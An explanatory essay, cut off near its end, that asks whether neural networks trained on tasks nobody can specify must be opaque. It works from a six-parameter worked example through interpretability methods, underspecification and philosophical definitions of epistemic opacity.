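# Are systems trained on tasks we cannot specify bound to be opaque?

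## Programs that are trained instead of written

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It adjusts them repeatedly until the program's outputs score well on a collection of examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise faces, translate between languages, predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions in chat services. For many of these tasks, nobody knows how to write a conventional program that does as well.

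The people who train a network can look up every number in it and still be unable to say how it tells one face from another. They also tend to resort to training when they cannot write down a rule for the task. This raises the question of whether a program that does what nobody could spell out must also be one that nobody can understand.

In a conventional program, someone chose each step. A program that finds the distance between two numbers might subtract the second from the first if the first is larger, and otherwise subtract the first from the second. Anyone who wonders why it gave 2 for 5 and 3 can find the instruction that produced that answer.

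### A network with six parameters

A neural network can do the same job. Call the two inputs x and y. The network computes two intermediate values, p and q, and from them an output, z:

```
p = max(0, a·x + b·y)
q = max(0, c·x + d·y)
z = e·p + f·q
```

The letters a to f are the parameters (also known as weights). Units like p and q are neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's output for a particular input is its activation. Activations change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

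Suppose training starts from a = 1, b = −0.5, c = −0.5, d = 1, e = 1 and f = 1. The first example is the pair 3 and 1, for which the right answer is 2. Then p is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The sum for q is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so q is 0. The output z is 2.5, which is 0.5 too high.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is, and this number is the loss. A common choice is the square of the error, here 0.5² = 0.25. The usual procedure for reducing the loss, gradient descent, works out a slope for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. It then moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction, by the rule

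new value = old value − step size × slope.

In this example the loss rises by 1 for each unit of z (twice the error, by elementary calculus). Raising a by a tiny amount raises z by three times that amount, because x is 3, so the slope for a is 3. By the same reasoning the slope for b is 1, and the slope for e is 2.5, the activation of p. The neuron q is at zero and small changes to its parameters leave it there, so c, d and f have slopes of zero. With a step size of 0.01, one step of training looks like this:

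| Parameter | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 0.97 |
| b | −0.5 | 1 | −0.51 |
| c | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 2.5 | 0.975 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the same pair, p is now 2.40 and the output is 2.34. The loss has dropped from 0.25 to about 0.12. Training a large network takes a huge number of such steps, over many examples.

Setting a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, e = 1 and f = 1 brings the loss to zero on every pair. Other settings also work, such as doubling a and b and halving e, which gives exactly the same outputs, so training need not produce simple numbers.

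With this setting the network gives 24 for the pair 41 and 17, whether or not that pair was in the training data. Doing well on cases outside the training data is called generalisation, and it depends on what the data contained. Suppose the first number had been positive and more than twice the second in every training pair. The neuron q would then have stayed at zero during training, so gradient descent would never have changed its parameters. The network could reach a loss of zero on the training pairs and still answer 2.5 for the pair 1 and 3.

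### From six parameters to a language model

A programmer can write a function that subtracts two numbers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggest the harder exercise of writing a function that sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, given only the brightness values of the pixels. People invented deep learning, the training of networks with many layers of neurons, because functions like this are so hard to write down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Training produces the edge detectors, without engineers designing them, because they help to lower the loss.

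A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict how a text continues. Most current ones use a design called the transformer, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work for people outside the field. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of the model Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. Each layer has two parts: attention, which lets the list at each position draw on the lists at earlier positions but not later ones, and a network of the kind worked through above, with far more neurons. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation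 again for the next.

Here the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Developers spend weeks or months on this stage, using billions or trillions of examples. Then they train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, which turns a text predictor into something that answers questions helpfully. Nobody writes down how to answer a question at either stage.

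### Looking inside

Anyone who has a trained network's parameters can read all of them. Companies often keep the parameters of their best models private, so outsiders work mostly on models whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher with the parameters can record every activation on any input, and can run the network on the same input again and get the same result. Simon and colleagues even say that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, not opacity.

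Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Chris Olah, one of the first people to study the insides of networks systematically, lists the differences in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and eventually loses access to them because the probe must come out or the animal dies. Even a complete map of the connections between neurons would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, researchers can read the strength of every connection, and any laboratory can examine the same neuron in the same network. Networks can also be much smaller. The first visual area of the human cortex has around 150 million neurons, while Olah estimates that the corresponding part of InceptionV1, a closely studied image network, has about a thousand distinct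 ones, few enough to look at individually.

Yet measuring a network exactly has not by itself explained how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks "aren't built; they're grown". In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the form of software that a processor runs, which lacks the programmer's variable names and comments. Engineers can sometimes work out what such a program does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do the same for networks, using their parameters and activations to work out the algorithm they carry out.

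Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the six-parameter network, p represents how far the first number exceeds the second. Researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves. A pattern across many neurons can also represent a feature, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks much harder to interpret.

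The definition of "feature" matters for the larger question. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), counts a property as a feature only if people can interpret it. Olah finds such definitions unsatisfactory because they exclude in advance any feature that humans do not understand. Olah prefers to think of features as the independent units into which a network's activity divides, whether or not anyone has a word for them. The wider sense is better here because the narrow one would make every feature intelligible by definition.

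A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. The neuron p with its parameters a, b and e is a circuit because it handles the pairs in which the first number is larger. In an image network, curve detectors connect to later neurons that respond to more complicated shapes.

Researchers test a guess about a circuit by interfering with it. One method is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what depended on it, typically by setting activations to zero or to their average. Ablating p in the trained distance network changes the answer for 5 and 3 from 2 to 0 but leaves the answer for 3 and 5 at 2.

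Activation patching is more selective. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. On the pair 9 and 2, p is 7. Copying that 7 into a run on 5 and 3 changes the output from 2 to 7, as it should if p carries the size of the difference. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a language model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If copying one internal state from the Paris run into the Rome run makes the model answer "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

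In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer patching over ablation because an activation holds many kinds of information at once. It may reflect that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Ablation can disturb all of these at once, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence changes the language and keeps the landmark.

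Both methods have a weakness that brain researchers know well. When researchers briefly silence a song area in a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, but it recovers if they destroy the area permanently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the parallel with networks, where other parts can partly make up for an ablated one. The same change in output can also fit several accounts of what the altered part does. Such an experiment therefore shows that a part matters, but establishing what the part does takes further predictions and tests.

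### Turing's remark, and two answers

The gap between training a machine and understanding it is older than any of these techniques. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered how to program a machine to converse like a person. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish in fifty years if they worked steadily and discarded nothing. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a simple program like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments.

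Turing observed that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher can still predict its behavior to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have "a clear mental picture" of the machine's state at every moment, which Turing said people achieve only with a struggle. He was describing the teacher's usual situation, and did not argue that a teacher who studied the machine's insides would have to remain ignorant.

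Turing thought that written programs, too, can be hard to figure out. Earlier in the paper he describes a small one, using 1,000 units of storage, that answers any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough about it from its replies to predict the reply to a new number. The program's author knew how it worked, but there may be nobody who knows how a trained network works.

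One answer is that these systems must be opaque, in the rough sense that nobody knows how they reach their results. People train networks for tasks whose rule they cannot state. On this view, a network that succeeds has learned the rule they could not state, and looking at its parameters will not make that rule any easier to state. Dario Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that for decades the conventional wisdom was that seeing inside the models was impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe one possible obstacle, which they call "alien concepts". A model's computation depends on these concepts, but no amount of explanation could translate them into human terms.

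The other answer is that the opacity is not inevitable. People can often follow a rule they could not have thought of themselves, so the present ignorance may be due to the size of the networks and the newness of the tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a conjecture along these lines, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems of a suitable kind, and in its weak version they can understand most of it. They think interpretability research can succeed only if the weak version is true, but they offer no argument that it is.

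## What it means that a task cannot be specified

The argument that opacity is inevitable starts from the claim that people cannot write down the rule for the tasks they train networks to do. This can mean that nobody can say which outputs are right, or that nobody knows how to produce them. A specification is a statement, made before training, that settles for every input what counts as a correct output. A method is a step-by-step procedure that produces correct outputs. A request for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is a specification. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication, but the request does not include a method for finding it.

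### Faces and chairs

Most people can tell that two photographs taken years apart show the same friend, and others who know the friend will agree. Nobody can state the rule they use in terms of pixels. Moving a lamp from one side of a face to the other changes the brightness of nearly every pixel and leaves the person the same. The instruction "name the person who was in front of the camera" picks out the right answer, but it relies on a fact outside the picture. People can therefore label any number of photographs without being able to say which patterns of pixels should get which label.

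Economists met this difficulty when they asked which jobs computers would take over. In 2014 the labour economist David Autor used the phrase "Polanyi's paradox" to explain why computers had not taken over some jobs. The phrase refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. A programmer has to spell out every step, so computers took over work that follows explicit rules. People kept the tasks they could do but not explain, such as riding a bicycle or telling a clever joke. Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, summarises the forecast that went with this view, that mid-level jobs would disappear, leaving highly educated work at one end and mostly service work at the other. Piore thinks Autor's conclusions were premature, partly because nobody knows whether people could put such knowledge into rules if they tried.

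Experts' own attempts to state what they know are a poor guide to whether it can be put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), notes that language models extracted from experts' conversations improved later answers more than the experts' own statements of what they knew. These notes fall well short of a complete rule, but the experts had left out things that could be put into words.

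Autor (2022) later revised the argument, using chairs as the example. A definition of "chair" that is too narrow excludes stools and rocking chairs, and one that is too broad includes tables and countertops. Yet a network trained on labelled pictures can identify chairs accurately. Autor concludes that "computers now know more than they can tell us", and adds that the way a network represents a problem has essentially no relationship to the problem's structure as a person would understand it. The chair example shows only that engineers can train a network without supplying a rule. Whether a person could find and follow a rule in the trained network is a separate question that requires looking inside networks.

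### Chess

The rules of chess define exactly what a win is, and a short program can check whether a position is checkmate. The rules also determine which moves are best, because a program could in principle follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. No computer can do this for the whole game, since with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking just ten moves ahead for each player means following about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines of play.

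Chess has a specification, but the only known method for playing it perfectly is far too slow to run. Long before they had good neural networks, programmers wrote programs that searched some moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by rules of thumb, such as the value of each piece. One of these programs beat the world champion in 1997. Today's strongest chess programs use trained networks to judge positions. If such a network is opaque, the reason cannot be that nobody could specify what counts as winning.

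People also train networks for tasks that they could program directly. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, criticizes researchers for training a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. The column describes learning from examples as the right choice for faces, where people have no explicit knowledge to put into a program. So the fact that engineers trained a system is weak evidence that nobody could have specified its task.

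### A helpful answer

Suppose someone asks a chat service whether to repay a loan early. One answer gives the amount of interest this would save. Another begins with a question about whether the lender charges a penalty. Many people could say which answer they find more helpful, but few could write a definition of helpfulness that gives the right result for every question and answer.

Judging which answer is more helpful differs from recognising a face because there may be no independent fact to settle a disagreement. A passport office can correct a witness who names the wrong person. If two people disagree about which answer is more helpful, they can point to consequences or think longer, but the result is another judgment. Autor and Manyika (2025) describe many expert decisions similarly in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. There is no single best way to care for a cancer patient or write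 a legal brief, but some attempts are much better than others. They also point out that even the best experts are fallible and inconsistent, so a system that learns from expert judgments can learn their mistakes too.

Goals like this are a large part of why people want to understand trained systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formalised a problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. Nobody can do the same for a consideration that is missing from the formal problem. For example, a lender may want its loan decisions to be fair but be unable to turn fairness into a complete formula. An explanation of how the system decides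 would give people a chance to notice what the formula left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people can do without explanations for sorting letters by postal code.

Their claim is about the demand for explanations and does not imply that explanations are hard to get. It is also so broad that it counts scientific curiosity as a case of incompleteness, on the grounds that nobody can completely state what knowledge is. By that standard, a researcher who wants to learn from a chess network faces an incomplete problem, even though the rules of chess are complete. A narrower version is more useful here. When people cannot state everything they want from a system, good test scores are not enough to show that they got it.

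### The training objective is always exact

Gradient descent needs a loss that a computer can calculate, so engineers must always specify the training objective exactly, even if they cannot specify the task they have in mind. For next-word prediction, the loss at each position in a text is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 3.0 if it gave that token a probability of 0.05. Computing the loss requires only the text and the model's probabilities.

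Suppose a web page wrongly says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05 has a higher loss on this sentence than a model that favors "Sydney", so training on it pushes the model towards the mistake. The objective precisely measures how well the model predicts text, but not whether its answers are true, which is what a developer may want.

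Preferences go through the same conversion. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network to predict those choices. That network scores the language model's answers, and developers train the model to get higher scores. The score is exact, although nobody has defined helpfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the same kind of gap in medicine, where engineers might optimise a system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

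### Several networks with the same score

Even an exact objective does not determine which network training produces. In the six-parameter network, training only on pairs whose first number is more than twice the second would leave c at its starting value of −0.5. Setting c to −1 would fit those pairs just as well, but only −1 gives the right answer for the pair 1 and 3.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. One of their cases is a simple model of an epidemic. Let N be the size of the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average length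 of the illness, D:

change in I per day = β · I · S/N − I/D.

At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data determine only this difference. For example, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day illness gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started the fitting from.

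This model is not opaque, since its two parameters both have a plain meaning. A system can therefore have either underspecification or opacity without the other.

For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same design repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. They checked that the resulting networks scored alike on an ordinary test. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, gave these results:

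| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| The same photographs, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The seed explains why some copies did noticeably worse than others on pixelated pictures, but not most of the drop, since all fifty did badly. The copies' scores on ordinary pictures poorly predicted which would do worst. The copies also made different mistakes: two copies disagreed on about 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

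A test on language models came closer to showing what the networks relied on. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to rate how similar two sentences are, and all the models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model linked professions with women or men. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so models with nearly the same score relied on gender to very different degrees.

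Later studies looked at seeds in language models trained from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving researchers ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Greater size may therefore reduce underspecification, at least in what models predict on average, though two models could still reach the same predictions by different computations.

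*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they say that one model beats another, because changing the random seed alone can change a model's results.

A request to a finished model can be underspecified too. Someone might ask for a program that sorts a list without saying in which order. Such gaps are easy to miss because a model may keep interpreting the request the same way, so consistent answers don't prove that the request had only one meaning. In an experiment reported in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers removed information from short programming problems and asked models for ten programs for each. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete problems in one collection, depending on the model and the version of the problems, all ten programs behaved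 the same way.

If training on the same objective can produce different networks, we cannot explain how any one of them works from the objective alone. An explanation of one network may also be wrong for another trained the same way with a different random seed.

### Six tasks compared

The table below describes the six intended tasks. All have an exact training objective, and any of them can be underspecified if the training data are too narrow. Two are small enough to state in full. One is modular addition, which wraps around as on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The other is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

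An argument based on the lack of a specification applies most clearly to helpfulness. It doesn't apply to chess, where people can specify the task and lack only a practical method. It applies to next-word prediction only if the real goal is more than predicting text.

| Task | Specification known? | Method known? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes: add, then subtract twelve if the result is too large |
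| Position of the second-largest number | Yes, given a rule for ties | Yes: go through the list, keeping track of the two largest so far |
| Curve detection in photographs | Partly: geometry defines a curve, but people judge whether a faint or broken edge counts | Roughly: look for short edges whose direction turns steadily |
| Chess | Yes | For perfect play, only one that is too slow to run |
| Next-word prediction | Yes, for existing text: the token that comes next | No handwritten method comes close to trained networks |
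| Helpfulness | No: people can only judge particular answers | No |

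## What it means for a system to be opaque

Opacity is a property of a system, while a missing specification concerns the task the system performs. People use the word "opaque" for several conditions, some of which go away when a company publishes a file or a user learns to program. The claim that trained networks must be opaque requires a stronger sense of the word.

### Humphreys's two definitions

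The most frequently cited definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. These can involve so many steps that no person or group could go through them all. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two terms, where X is a knower and t is a time:

- A process is epistemically opaque to X at t exactly when it has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
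- The opacity is essential exactly when X, being the kind of knower that X is, could not know every such element.

Both definitions treat opacity as relative to a knower. Turing's small program, which answers one sixteen-figure number with another, is opaque to people who see only its replies but not to its author. A process can also stop being opaque to someone once they work it out.

The definition of essential opacity does not mention time, but what people can know depends on the methods they have at that point. Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers can solve only approximately, the opacity of the computers' step-by-step process would disappear. Greif concludes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "essential" does not mean absolute, and that a process is essentially opaque to people for as long as they have no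 realistic way around their limits.

Some writers locate opacity in the system instead. According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who try to make AI explainable implicitly treat opacity as an intrinsic property that results from a system's complexity. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. But even if the cause lies in the system, whether the system is opaque can depend on who is trying to understand it, just as whether a crate is too heavy depends on who is lifting it.

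Humphreys's definitions are also strict, because ignorance of a single relevant element makes a process opaque. What counts as relevant varies. One mathematician may consider a step part of a proof's justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. In a neural network, the relevant elements might be the parameters or the features and circuits, and whether the network counts as opaque depends heavily on which we choose.

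### Reasons for not knowing

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes opacity due to secrecy, to lack of technical skill, and to the way machine learning works at the scale where it is useful. When a bank's network turns down a loan application, the reason may be hidden from the applicant because the bank keeps the program secret, or because the applicant could not read it anyway. The bank's own engineers may also be unable to find the reason, even with the whole program in front of them. Training adjusts a huge number of parameters to lower a loss, and the result need not suit human reasoning. Disclosure would end the secrecy and education would supply the skill, but neither would remove this third kind of opacity.

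People may understand one part of a computation but not another. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes the algorithm, the code that implements it, and a particular run on particular hardware and data. The six-parameter network's algorithm, at its ideal setting, is to subtract the smaller number from the larger, and its code is three lines and six numbers. Someone who knows all of this could still be puzzled by a run in which a faulty memory chip turned a 3 into a 7.

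Duede and Davey (2024) apply Creel's levels to neural networks in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Students in a first course on machine learning often write a training procedure themselves, so its algorithm and code can both be inspected. But people generally cannot state the algorithm that the trained network follows, so they also cannot say how the network's numbers implement it.

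The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network learned (h-opacity) from not knowing what it learned (w-opacity). Someone could know every update made in training the six-parameter network without noticing that p measures how far the first number exceeds the second. Another person could notice this from the finished network alone, without knowing any of the updates.

### Looking for the cause

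Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of opacity and asks which properties of a network are enough to cause each. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a given output for a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Doctors can explain a cancer diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

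Other writers have blamed five properties of networks:

- Size: they have very many parameters.
- Continuity: they calculate with smoothly varying values, not just yes and no.
- Nonlinearity: doubling an input need not double the output.
- Instrumentality: they rely on internal quantities to which nobody assigned a meaning.
- Incrementality: training adjusts the parameters on small batches of examples, one batch after another.

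To test whether one of these properties is sufficient for opacity, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people already understand and sees whether the model becomes opaque. Søgaard does this instead of removing the property from an opaque network because, if opacity has several causes, the network could remain opaque without it. Similarly, if a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

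The starting models are decision trees and Naive Bayes models. A decision tree applies a series of tests, and each result determines the next test. The tree in Søgaard's example outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Naive Bayes weighs each clue separately, using frequencies from the training data. Suppose "refund" appears in 4% of junk messages and 1% of ordinary ones. The word then quadruples the odds that a message is junk. If "meeting" is half as common in junk as in ordinary messages, it halves the odds, so the two words together double them.

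Søgaard concludes that size is enough for inference-opacity. If a Naive Bayes model rates a film review as positive because it contains eight positive words and four negative ones, readers can follow the inference. As reviews get longer, the number of relevant words exceeds what anyone can keep in mind. Most people could not follow a decision tree with a million nested questions either. Size is not enough for training-opacity, because even in a huge Naive Bayes model each parameter is a simple frequency that anyone can calculate from the data.

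Neither continuity nor nonlinearity makes a system opaque by itself. Naive Bayes works with probabilities and a small tree can test whether someone is over fifteen, yet both are easy to understand. So is the tree for boxes and cylinders, which is nonlinear. Søgaard also works through two steps similar to those that neurons perform. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second takes the result, f, and replaces it with 4f + 3 if f is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Together they give x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is above 15 and at most 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30. A long chain of such steps would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to the chain's size.

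Søgaard's example for instrumentality is mass, which is volume multiplied by density. A small decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to follow than one that splits on volume. This is a weak test, because physicists know what mass means, while the complaint about networks is that nobody knows what their internal quantities mean. Søgaard's better example is clustering methods, which people generally regard as transparent even though the groups they sort data into need not match any category in the world.

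Incrementality produces training-opacity even in tiny models. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to the value that would fit the current example. If that value is 1 for the first example and 3 for the second, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then 1.75. In the reverse order, it moves to 1.5 and then 1.25. After millions of examples in an order that nobody recorded, no one could say how the final value came about. But incrementality doesn't cause inference-opacity. A random draw could in principle produce the same parameters without any training, and that network would be just as easy or hard to understand.

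| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

The exception in the last row covers methods such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree from one example at a time but always ends with the same tree.

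Critics could object that the five properties jointly cause opacity. Søgaard replies that many networks lack at least one of them. Some have no nonlinear steps, and others use parameters with only two possible values. The relevant networks are all large, instrumental and incremental, but so are some methods usually called transparent, such as online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as data arrive. Søgaard also reports finding no small inference-opaque model in the literature and hypothesizes that none exist.

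The reply answers only part of the objection, and Søgaard does not prove that size is the only cause of opacity. People can understand a small random forest, but Søgaard considers a large one opaque. The comparison therefore does not rule out that size hinders understanding more when thousands of nonlinear neurons depend on one another than when a model weighs each word separately. The hypothesis also needs a definition of "small" other than "small enough to understand", especially since some small networks have proved hard to explain.

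If size is the main cause, the remedy is a smaller model that behaves like the original. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full page. The best summary of a network would minimise

difference in outputs + λ × number of parameters in the summary,

where λ sets how much brevity matters. Cutting 95% of a million parameters still leaves 50,000, which is too many for anyone to follow. Nor does a match in outputs guarantee a faithful explanation, because the smaller model may reach the same answers by a different computation.

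### Opacity of the learning process

Søgaard thinks that someone with the full training history has access to what produced a network's parameters, though summarising that history would be hard. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, observe that network designers can have full access to training and still not understand it. They use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how the parameters change during training and of the patterns in that change. They trace it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

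One is sensitivity to starting values. Biologists use a simple formula to model how a population changes from one generation to the next:

next value = 4 × current value × (1 − current value).

A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 after ten steps, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Stein and Raidl find that networks are sensitive in this way to the rule for drawing their random starting parameters, more than to the parameters' exact values. They cite a 2015 experiment in which a network failed to learn when researchers drew the parameters from one bell curve, but learned when they used one of a different width.

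According to Stein and Raidl, researchers who train networks lack pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee roughly what a choice will lead to without running the calculation. These researchers already have the exact rule, since they can read the training program, whereas scientists who study the weather also have to work out which equations describe it.

Feedback between parameters makes training harder to analyse. In the six-parameter network, the slope for a depends on e and the slope for e depends on a, so each affects how the other changes. In a large network, the update to one parameter can depend on all the others. Researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of how individual parameters change in realistic networks, so they rely heavily on experiments. Others have failed to reproduce some of the published results.

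The third feature is sensitivity to the training data and their order. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which researchers changed a single training picture too slightly for anyone to see. The resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test pictures.

Stein and Raidl argue that all three features are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would change the learning itself. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may hence be irreducible". They also claim that learning opacity is not due to cognitive limitations. This seems to conflict with their own account, in which two of the three features reduce what researchers can foresee. A researcher who could foresee more would find the same training less opaque, as Humphreys's definition implies.

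A system that is complex in its details can still follow simpler patterns at a larger scale. Nobody can derive the outcome of every hunt in a forest, but two equations can describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of detail at which to study networks. But they also say that attempts to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless engineers build interpretable systems from the outset. Their argument doesn't support going that far, because someone may be able to explain the algorithm a network carries out even if nobody can explain the network's history.

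### A directory, a tree and a published network

A city's telephone directory might have a million entries. No one knows them all, and no rule predicts people's numbers from their names, yet the directory isn't mysterious. The only elements relevant to looking up one number are the alphabetical order and a single line of print, so the lookup is not opaque in Humphreys's sense. But every line is relevant to someone who has to vouch for the whole directory, and no one person could know them all.

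Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity concerns why a system gives its outputs in general. This is easy to explain for the directory, which gives the number printed beside the name. So size alone does not seem to be enough to make a system inference-opaque, contrary to what Søgaard concludes. The number of parts that affect a single answer and the way they combine matter more.

An expert might be able to explain one output of a system without being able to say what the system does in general. In a decision tree with a billion branches, thirty questions are enough to reach any one branch if each question splits the remaining branches evenly, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. An expert could read the thirty answers and say why the tree gave a particular output, though the answers would be less useful if the questions were all like "Is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.31?" In a lopsided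 tree, some outputs might come only after millions of questions. Nobody could read the whole tree, whatever its shape, so experts could say what it does in general only if its branches followed some pattern.

If a company publishes all billion parameters of a network, they are no longer secret, but a single output may depend on most of them at once and so remain hard to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise in it the properties that interest people, such as turbulence or temperature.

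Whether the published network is essentially opaque depends on which elements are relevant. If they are the individual parameters, every large network is essentially opaque, because no human being can know a billion numbers. By that standard, so are a telephone directory and any conventional program with too many lines for one person to know. The claim that trained networks must be opaque is therefore worth arguing about only if the relevant elements are the features and circuits that make up the network's algorithm. Publishing the parameters does not reveal these, but human nature does not obviously prevent people from finding them.

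### Learning from an opaque system

People already rely on one another's judgment without being able to see how it was reached. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, all happened to have bushy eyebrows. The doctor may now unknowingly use eyebrows to help diagnose the disorder, and nobody can inspect the doctor's reasoning to find out. By contrast, anyone with a network's parameters can inspect all of its calculations, however hard they are to interpret.

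Scientists can also learn about the world from models whose workings they do not fully know. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no coin meets that condition, and by then the board is segregated. The model shows that mild individual preferences could be enough to segregate a neighbourhood.

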